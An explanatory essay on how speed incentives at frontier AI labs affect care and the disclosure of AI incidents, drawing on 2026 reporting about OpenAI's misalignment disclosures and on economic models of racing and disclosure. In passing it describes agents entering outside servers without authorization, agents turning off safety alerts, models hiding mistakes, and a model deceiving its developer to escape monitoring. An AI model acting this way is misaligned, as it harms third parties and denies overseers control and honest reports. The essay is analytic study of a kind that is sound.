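# Rewards for speed in AI companies, and how leadership affects the disclosure of AI incidents

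## How speed, care and disclosure are connected

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and a lab that releases a strong model before its rivals stands to gain all three.

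Careful work slows AI companies down, because testing a model before release, monitoring it in use, containing it during risky experiments and investigating what went wrong all take time and staff. "Care" here means any work of this kind that lowers the chance or size of harm. A lab's reward structure is everything that people or the company gain from their actions: salary, shares, promotion and praise for a person, and revenue and investment for the company. Critics suspect that these rewards favour speed so strongly that labs take too little care and tell the public late, or never, about what goes wrong.

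### Three claims

That suspicion bundles together three claims. Each could be true while the other two are false, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Rewards for speed reduce care.
2. Reduced care produces more incidents, or worse ones.
3. Rewards and the conduct of leaders decide whether staff report incidents, and whether the company then publishes them.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past industrial disasters can teach AI developers, describes how rewards might reduce care. Risk assessment adds cost and delays projects, so incentives tend to move effort away from safety and towards new functions. The review also describes a less visible version, in which staff keep up risk management routines for their own sake, without actually reducing risk. A lab could run as many tests as it did last year and still take less care, so counts of tests, staff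 or testing days are only partial measures of care.

The claim that less care leads to more incidents needs evidence. Kroll and colleagues work in the tradition of systems safety, which separates a hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm) from a loss (the harm itself). It holds that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because they arise from the way software, people and organization interact. A lab may cut a test that would never have found anything, and another may test its model exhaustively but still have an accident because of how the model, the network and the habits of the night shift interact. The review makes a good case that permanent rush is a common precondition of disaster, but it can't establish how often rush leads to disaster, because it relies on cases that ended in one and organizations that rushed without consequences rarely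 enter such a collection.

The claim about reporting involves two decisions. An employee who sees an incident decides whether to report it internally, and the company then decides whether to disclose it. How careful the lab is doesn't determine either decision. A hasty lab could have more incidents than a careful one and still disclose them more fully and quickly. One possible link between the claims is what Kroll and colleagues call a culture of "no bad news", which would suppress warnings before an accident as well as reports after it.

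### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people running it, caused harm or acted without authorization. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. This wording comes from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. A misalignment finding is an observation that a model acted against its developer's intentions, whether or not this affected anyone outside the company.

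A single event can be an incident, a near miss and a misalignment finding. Suppose an agent under test guesses the password of an outside server, looks around and changes nothing. This is an incident because the agent acted without authorization, a near miss because it could have done damage but didn't, and a misalignment finding because the developer didn't intend the behavior. The company chooses which one of these descriptions to record.

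Official definitions of an AI incident give little guidance, because they disagree. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use, including those of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard".

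| Definition | Does it require actual harm? | What it covers short of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No | Events that nearly caused harm |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | Nothing; "hazard" is a separate term |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | In most of its categories | A model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

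The password-guessing agent could enter the AI Incident Database but would probably fall outside the OECD and EU definitions. California's definition would cover it only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. By contrast, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

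### Why the label affects publication

In September 2026, after Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept one of that year's incidents to itself, the company explained that how it disclosed an incident depended on how it classified it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* reproduces the full statement. OpenAI had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", so it wrote about it later, in research publications such as system cards, the reports on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. When misalignment had led to a security breach at another firm, OpenAI instead followed a security playbook and, by its own account, went public the day after it began working with that firm.

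This explanation deserves some suspicion because the company gave it in its own defence after journalists had exposed it, but the sorting step existed before the dispute. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, staff first assess whether an event "qualifies as an AI safety incident", then determine its severity, and then analyse whether any law requires a report or whether other outreach is advisable. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents. If staff decide that an event doesn't qualify, they may never consider whether to disclose it. European rules leave a similar gap. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that misalignment which causes neither doesn't fit cleanly into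 any category.

Staff may have sincerely filed an event as research, after which nobody thought of publishing it. Or someone may have wanted to keep the event quiet and found the research label convenient. The paperwork would look much the same in both cases, so an outsider cannot tell which happened.

OpenAI opened a third route on 16 September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable. By October, OpenAI was using this kind of report for an internal matter that involved no outside party, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). So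 the research label no longer rules out a separate public report, but the choice of track still determines how long the public may wait. The wait can be longest for the most serious cases, because those that involve third parties tend to need a larger investigation.

### One event, four dates

In an invented case, a lab is testing an agent on 1 June when the agent gets into a freight company's servers and copies some files. Nobody at the lab notices until 20 July, when an engineer reading old logs sees the connection. The lab tells the freight company on 25 July and publishes an account on 3 September.

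| Date | What happens | Name of the date | Days since the event | Days since awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The agent enters the servers | Event | 0 | – |
| 20 July | An engineer notices | Awareness | 49 | 0 |
| 25 July | The lab tells the freight company | Notification | 54 | 5 |
| 3 September | The lab publishes | Publication | 94 | 45 |

Unless otherwise qualified, "disclosure delay" means the time between a lab learning of an incident and disclosing it. If a lab discovers an incident after 49 days and discloses it 45 days later, the disclosure delay is 45 days, though a newspaper could also correctly report a delay of 94. The first 49 days measure detection, which depends on whether the lab kept logs and how soon somebody read them. The remaining 45 measure the lab's willingness to disclose what it knew.

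The 45-day delay depended on more than the lab's willingness to disclose. The lab may have needed two weeks to work out what the agent had copied, or the freight company may have asked for time to repair its servers. The disclosure trigger, meaning whatever led to publication, also matters. It can be the company's own decision, the victim, outside researchers, journalists or a legal duty. If the lab published on 3 September because a reporter had called on 2 September, the 45 days show how long the incident stayed secret, but not how long the lab would have waited on its own.

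Notification needs its own line in the table because a lab can meet every reporting deadline without telling the public anything. Under the EU code, as The Next Web explains, those deadlines run from the moment the lab becomes aware of an incident, and reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

The awareness date is the most open to interpretation of the four. Strictly, it is the day someone at the company first knew, which here is 20 July, when the engineer did. A lab that instead counted from 10 August, when its executives read a summary, would calculate a delay of 24 days. The European Commission's template for incident reports asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't formally define any of them. As a partial remedy, they mention requiring people filing reports to mark each date as known, estimated or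 unknown.

Measuring the disclosure delay from when a lab becomes aware of an incident also makes labs that don't check for incidents look better than they should. If the engineer had opened the logs on 1 September, the disclosure delay would have been two days, but the freight company would have gone three months without being warned that its files were stolen. Comparing labs therefore requires both the disclosure delay and the total time that those affected went without warning.

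### Three readings of silence

If a lab publishes no incidents for a year, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none, had some but did not look for them, or found some and withheld them. In the second case, the lab stays silent because organizations "cannot disclose behavior they never detect", as Buie-Moltz writes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, an article from the University of Virginia's business school about a breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

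The same trouble affects every published count, and a line of arithmetic shows how. If a lab has N incidents, detects a share d of them and publishes a share p of those it detects, the public sees

published incidents = N × d × p.

A lab that has 10 incidents and detects and publishes them all reports 10. A lab that has 100, detects a fifth of them and publishes half of those also reports 10. If the second lab takes more care and doubles the share it detects, its published count rises to 20, although its models behave no worse than before. The same effect complicated a well-known hospital study of error reports. A raw count therefore cannot show that reduced care produces more incidents, because care affects the share detected (d) as well as the number of incidents (N), and rewards and leadership may affect the share published (p).

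OpenAI has attached a similar warning to its own reports, saying that the cases are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs (Varghese, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*). According to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*, the first six were not all the cases the company knew about, and it called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

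It is not clear that punishing silence helps, since a regulator can punish only what it learns about. Timothy Laseter, a professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that firms will hide problems if reporting them automatically brings penalties or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker, drawing on product recalls, wants incentives to disclose and credible consequences for firms that fail to act. Both rely on judgement and analogy, without data on AI companies. Their positions differ less than they seem to, because Laseter worries about penalties for reporting, while Parker wants consequences for firms that do not report.

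Outsiders can sometimes tell the three readings apart. A victim may find traces in its own systems, and independent testers may see behaviour that the lab missed. The testers that matter most for the events of 2026 are METR and Irregular. METR is a non-profit research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own. OpenAI credits it with first proposing responsible scaling policies, an early form of what are now called safety frameworks. In these published policies, companies state which model capabilities require which safeguards. Irregular is a security company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. How much either can see of a lab's unreleased models depends largely on the access the lab grants.

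### Safety culture and leadership signals

In the invented case, the lab has no rule on 20 July for how odd a log entry must look before the engineer interrupts her manager. Her decision depends on the lab's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organization treats danger when no rule applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, marked by blame and denial, through reactive and bureaucratic ones to "generative" cultures. It advises auditors to check whether a company has a policy and whether it also looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

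The distinction between policy and culture matters because policies are much easier to grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker Nvidia 75% for its incident escalation procedures, based on passages in its framework that include a recommendation for regular safety drills. The framework doesn't show whether anyone holds these drills, which is a matter of culture.

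Psychological safety is the narrower belief among staff that they can report errors and doubts without punishment. A company cannot create this belief just by writing a policy, such as OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, which protects employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. An engineer who saw a colleague lose a promotion after holding up a launch may know her rights and still say nothing. Automatic monitoring only partly makes up for such silence. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the share may differ for agents that misbehave during tests.

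Leaders shape that belief through what they fund, praise, punish and say. In the engineer's case, funding decides whether anyone has time to read old logs. The engineer can judge what leaders praise and punish by what happened to the last person who brought bad news, and can notice whether the chief executive ever describes a delayed release as a good decision. When these signals conflict, staff have reason to give more weight to a budget or a promotion than to a speech, because the company has to give something up to fund a project or promote someone.

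It is harder to show that a leader caused a disclosure than to observe the signal the leader sends. A chief executive who postpones a launch may do so out of conviction, or because a large customer or a new law required it. To show that leadership itself affects disclosure, a study would have to compare the same company under different leaders, or companies under similar commercial pressure whose leaders behave differently.

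## Economic theory: why rewards for speed can reduce care

Paying for one kind of work can crowd out another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave this idea its standard form in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, employees have several tasks, and employers can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores have a reason to drill for the test and neglect what it doesn't cover, such as curiosity.

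### One engineer, two tasks

Suppose an engineer at a lab decides how much effort to put into speed (*s*) and how much into care (*c*). The lab pays *a* for each unit of speed and *b* for each unit of care. The effort costs the engineer

½(s² + c²) + γsc.

The squares make each further unit of a task more tiring than the last. The final term links the two tasks. If γ (gamma) is above zero, effort on one task makes the other more tiring, as happens when both draw on the same hours and the same attention. The engineer chooses the *s* and *c* that make pay minus cost as large as possible. At that point one more unit of speed costs exactly what it earns, so a = s + γc, and for the same reason b = c + γs. Solving the two equations gives

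c = (b − γa) / (1 − γ²).

The reward for speed appears in the formula for care, with a minus sign. Here are the results for γ = 0.5 and b = 0.6:

| Reward for speed (*a*) | Reward for care (*b*) | Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |

Care falls to zero even though the lab never changed the reward for care. This can happen even if the engineer isn't greedy, because *b* can include professional pride or fear of an accident as well as money, and a strong enough reward for speed outweighs those too. The formula doesn't describe an engineer who refuses to go below some minimum of care, however large the reward for speed.

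A lab could protect care by raising both rewards together, but it has to attach *b* to something it can measure. In the example, a lab that raises *a* from 1.0 to 1.2 could keep care at 0.13 by raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.7. Everyone can see when a model ships, but the main result of care is accidents that don't happen. If careless work carries a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and careful work a 1% chance, the careless team still has an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years, against 90% for the careful one, so a manager could hardly use a clean record to tell them apart. The lab could instead pay a bonus per test, but that would reward the number of tests rather than care, and Kroll and colleagues' warning about routines that staff keep up for their own sake would apply.

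In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, employees also dislike risk to their income. Pay based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck, and the employer has to pay employees extra to accept that risk, so it is often cheaper to keep *b* low. When *b* is low, a high *a* does more damage. They therefore advise weakening the reward for the easily measured task, sometimes to the point of paying a flat salary, even though the employer could measure that task well.

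Their other advice is to split the job. If one person works only on speed and another only on care, the tasks are no longer linked, and care in the example is 0.6 whatever the lab pays for speed. This works only if the two jobs are actually separate. If the person in charge of the release also decides how many days the tester gets with the model, the two tasks compete for time again.

In the model, care falls if the tasks compete and the lab rewards speed more strongly, but the model doesn't establish by how much. Nobody has measured γ at a frontier lab, and what the labs actually pay for is a separate, factual question.

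### A race with one winner

Models of races between companies explain why a lab might lose by following this advice and weakening its rewards for speed.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work cites. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would affect everyone. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

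A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, and when *e* is 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, then each of *n* teams settles on a safety of μ/(ne), or 1 if that is larger. No team can do better by changing its choice alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. If everyone knows everything, the leader can afford to spend its lead on safety. It chooses its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again with a ceiling of 1, because with any more safety than that the runner-up would find it worthwhile to skimp and overtake. Setting μ to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

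| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The danger rises with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about where they stand in the race. *Racing to the precipice* calls the effect of knowledge surprising. If two teams know they are level, neither has a lead it can give up to take more care. A larger μ makes the race safer because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

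The percentages describe a hypothetical race with restrictive assumptions. It happens once and has one winner, the competitors make their choices only once, and only the winner's carelessness can cause harm. Labs today, by contrast, sell competing products at the same time and revise their plans every few months.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every player, rather than a single winner, ends up with a working technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser limits make the technology more competitive, but if any player's limits are looser than an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival reduces their own chances of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, everyone therefore chooses the same limits, and the most reckless player determines how loose those limits can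 be.

Polborn finds that adding competitors can reduce recklessness, and that recklessness is worst with two. When there are many competitors, a slightly stronger product rarely changes who wins. The gain from relaxing safety slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The result holds only if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Under Polborn's condition for an equilibrium, two competitors are more reckless than three only if the one that most values winning still values it less than avoiding disaster. That may not be true of a company that expects to dominate the world economy.

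### How much of the race comes from the prize

Three models from 2026 more closely resemble today's AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The danger rises with capability and the pace of change, and falls as safety knowledge grows. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that reaches the end of the period earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

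Delay is useful in this model because it gives safety knowledge time to accumulate. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by some minimum, which Gan calls the hurdle. If one rule bound all three labs, they would lose only by receiving their profits later, and the hurdle would be 0.25% a month. A lab that chooses for itself counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, and this triples the hurdle to 0.75%. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points and brings the hurdle to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

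| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Taking away the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk drops to 33% with the prize still in place, and the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger has more reason to chase any prize.

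None of these figures is an estimate of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the prize so that racing labs would choose the assumed 50%. The paper acknowledges that this partly builds in a large role for the prize. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the prize's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no prize of any strength reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the ignored danger already push labs past it. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, but argues that the figure for an all-out takeoff should be higher.

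Because safety's share is fixed, the labs in this model can't cut their safety research to go faster, so they give up time instead. The model is therefore relevant to whether a prize makes labs hurry, but much less to whether hurried labs test, monitor and investigate less.

### When rivals restrain each other

Companies that care only about profit may still choose not to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public institutions, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it, but once the leading firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

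The firms race when the danger from racing is low. When it is high, racing without end is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with the threshold is. In between, either pattern can be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In an example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down alone therefore reduces its earnings by about 1.5%, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down. The leader also keeps racing if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

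Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy does. When new models stay hidden inside a company for a while, a firm can exceed the shared pace and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint then survives only if the hidden period is short enough. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because teams in the older model choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowledge can only show them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, so visibility deters cheating. The newer model is the better guide on this point because labs do watch and respond to each other over years. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that when danger is high, each firm would stop if its rival stopped. But if neither can see clearly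 whether the other has, the two wear each other down in what economists call a war of attrition.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the trade-off between speed and care most directly. Firms divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the risk rises. The earlier paper, which Polborn also co-wrote, found that extra competitors have the opposite effect. In that model, firms that show restraint lose only competitive strength, while here safety uses up resources that could have gone to speed.

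When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, the authors suggest that this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions. That is possible, but executives who only wanted rules that burden smaller rivals would behave the same way.

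More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number it also makes the outcome safer, because firms spend some of it on safety.

The models differ on what a single careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's calibration, if one lab cuts its share to the level the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule achieves when it binds everyone. How rivals react depends on the size of the prize, and with Gan's numbers they don't react at all if the lab makes only a very small cut.

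### Customers who want safe models

All these economic models treat care as a cost in the competition for business. But a bank that builds a service on an AI model may pay more for one that won't leak its clients' data.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of this. Companies that buy access to an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among these buyers, as distinct from a race among the labs that sell AI, generally leads to more investment in safety. Audits and fines would increase that investment further, but they lower profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense.

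This objection succeeds only if the people who choose and pay for the model are also the ones its failures would hurt, if they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one before they buy, and if the extra they pay exceeds what the lab loses by releasing later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* casts doubt on the first condition for many harms, because they fall on third parties or are diffuse, delayed and hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim is not the lab's customer, and neither is the owner of a server that an agent breaks into during a test.

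The market is therefore likely to reward some kinds of care more than others. It gives labs a good reason to prevent errors that annoy paying users but a much weaker one to contain an experimental model that no user has seen.

### Lawsuits and lost reputation

Courts could fill that gap by making labs pay for damage to outsiders. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) starts from the ideal case in the economics of law. If companies are rational and well informed, and courts hold them liable for the harm they do, they take the amount of care that is best for society. One of the obstacles he lists is that a company can't pay more than it owns, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

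Suppose a lab worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected damage a year, so society should want it. But the lab can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by just $250 million a year, a quarter of what the precaution costs.

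Liability can give a lab enough reason to take care, despite rewards for speed, when the lab could afford to pay for an accident and a court could trace the accident back to it. Those conditions probably hold for many incidents, including most break-ins at other companies. They don't hold for the catastrophes in the race models, which may leave no defendant or no court. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that would inspect the labs. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business with a financial interest in the proposal, though he states that it didn't fund the research. Insurance also weakens the incentive to take care, because a company that has passed on its losses has less reason to avoid them.

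Reputation has a similar weakness. Trout expects a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, to damage the whole AI industry's standing. A careful lab would then suffer for a careless lab's accident, and each lab would get only part of the benefit of its own care. For reputation to give labs enough reason to be careful, the public would have to hear about failures and blame the right company. A lab can protect its name by preventing an incident or by keeping it quiet, and keeping it quiet may be cheaper.

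### When speed and care help each other

In the worked example, speed and care compete. If they instead help each other, γ is negative and a higher reward for speed increases care. With γ = −0.5 and b still 0.6, raising the reward for speed from 1.0 to 1.2 increases care from 1.47 to 1.60.

This is plausible for some kinds of care. Engineers with good automated tests can release sooner and with fewer faults, so a team that wants to move fast has a reason to build them. It is less plausible for an outside review in the last week before a launch, or for an inquiry into a strange log entry that turns out to be harmless, because both take time and staff away from the release. The sign of γ may well differ between kinds of care, and a lab could improve its automated checks while neglecting its investigations.

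*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view for the industry as a whole. It describes safety as an "alignment tax" that slows development, and cites the closure of safety teams at major labs as evidence that companies are choosing to minimise that tax. The closures are consistent with this explanation, but a reorganisation or a disagreement over strategy could also have caused them, and they don't show that safety teams slow development.

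A larger version of the objection is that racing ahead could itself produce safety, if stronger models made safety research much faster. The 2026 models largely rule this out by assumption. Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance at a fixed rate, and Gan's calibration keeps the productivity of safety research constant as models improve. Gan does test what happens if safety research is 25% more productive throughout. If the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they respond by racing harder, it falls only to 66%. Better safety research still helps, but the faster race cancels about a quarter of the gain. For the objection to hold fully, speed itself would have to improve safety research by enough to outweigh the danger it adds.

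## Economic theory: why companies report bad news late or never

Keeping an incident quiet protects a lab's reputation only if outsiders think better of a silent company than of one that admits to the incident. Two economists argued in 1981 that outsiders shouldn't think better of the silent company. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If a box held even three apples, the seller could charge more by labeling it "at least three", so a sensible buyer concludes that a box without a label is empty.

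The same reasoning applies to companies with news about themselves. Score the news from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), with every score equally likely. If outsiders value a silent company at the average, 50, every company with news above 50 gains by disclosing it. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 disclose too. The next average is 12.5, and so on, until only a company with the worst possible news has nothing to gain by disclosing it. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a general version for a salesman and a buyer, in which the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out.

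If the argument held for AI, labs would publish their incidents without any law, to avoid the suspicion of something worse.

### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of this research, lists the assumptions that unraveling requires. Most of them fit AI incidents poorly.

| Premise | Does it hold for AI incidents? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can check what the company says | In part. A victim can confirm a break-in, but nobody can easily confirm that nothing happened |
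| The company knows its own news, and outsiders know that it does | No. Labs miss incidents, and outsiders can't see how hard they look |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No |
| News fits on one scale from bad to good | Roughly. It is hard to rank a break-in against a model that deceives its testers |
| Outsiders know how common good and bad news are | No. Nobody has reliable counts |
| Companies don't influence each other through what they disclose | No. A few labs watch each other closely |
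| Buyers want the same things and will pay for any improvement | Doubtful. Many possible victims aren't customers |
| Outsiders assume the worst about silence | Doubtful. Economists have tested this in the laboratory |

Incidents are harder to check than apples. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A lab that had no incidents in a year would need to prove that statement, and it can't without an outside auditor. Careful labs therefore stay silent too, which gives outsiders less reason to suspect a lab that says nothing.

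A lab that publishes some incidents may still be withholding worse ones. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. A reader who applied this to a lab's incident reports would assume that the incidents left out are at least as bad as the worst one included.

### Companies that may have nothing to report

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the premise that outsiders know the company has news. In its model, the company has news with probability *p*. If it has none, it can't prove that. When the company is silent, outsiders can't tell whether it knows nothing or is hiding something.

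An informed company speaks if its news is above some threshold *T* and otherwise stays silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes from a course at Stanford, derives the threshold from a company whose news is exactly *T*. It must gain equally from speaking, which earns it a valuation of *T*, and from silence, which earns it the average value of all silent companies. With news spread evenly from 0 to 100, the silent companies consist of

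- uninformed companies, a share 1 − p of the total, with an average value of 50, and
- informed companies with news below *T*, a share p × T/100, with an average value of T/2.

The threshold therefore satisfies

T = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × T/100].

Multiplying out gives pT² + 200(1 − p)T − 10,000(1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

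For p = 0.5, the square root is 0.707, and T = 70.7 / 1.707, or about 41. For p = 0.9, the square root is 0.316, and T = 31.6 / 1.316, or about 24.

| Chance that the company is informed (*p*) | It hides news below | Chance that a company is hiding news | Share of silent companies that are hiding news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 46 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 25% | 50% |
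| 0.9 | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9% | 90% |

When companies are more likely to detect their own incidents, a silent company is less likely to have nothing to report, so outsiders value it less. A company with moderately bad news then does better by admitting it, while companies with the worst news stay silent longest.

But the chance that a company is hiding something stays between 21% and 25% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because a smaller share of informed companies hide their news but more companies have news to hide. Until detection is nearly certain, improving it mainly leads companies to disclose the milder incidents.

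The threshold also depends on what outsiders believe about *p*. A lab that improves its logs without telling anyone finds more incidents but faces no more suspicion when it says nothing. If an independent auditor publicly confirmed that the lab's monitoring was good, outsiders would be more suspicious of its silence. They are more likely to believe that a silent lab has found nothing if it has a reputation for poor monitoring.

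### What it costs to speak

Even a company that everyone knows has news may stay silent if disclosing it is costly. Robert Verrecchia modelled this in 1983 by adding a fixed cost *c* to disclosure. In the version Smith presents, a company at the threshold T gets T − c if it discloses and T/2, the average value of silent companies, if it doesn't. It is indifferent between the two, so T = 2c. Companies withhold all news below 20 when the cost is 10 points, and none disclose when it is 50 or more.

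Costs also limit the effect of better detection. With p = 0.9, a cost of 10 raises the threshold from 24 to about 35. As detection approaches certainty, the threshold falls only to 20.

Lawsuits are one such cost, since a published account of an incident gives the people it harmed evidence they can use in court. Smith reports that the model is often criticized for assuming the cost is the same whatever the news. The criticism applies to lawsuits, because more serious incidents bring larger claims. But as long as better news makes disclosure more attractive, the model still has a threshold, equal to twice the cost for a company whose news is exactly at that threshold.

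Disclosure can also reveal secrets that are useful to rivals. A full report on an escaped agent might show what the lab was training, how it tests and how capable its next model is. Smith cites research showing that companies often black out parts of contracts they have to file with the American financial regulator, which suggests that they take this risk seriously. A lab could publish the incident and leave out the technical detail, so the risk is a better reason to shorten a report than to withhold it.

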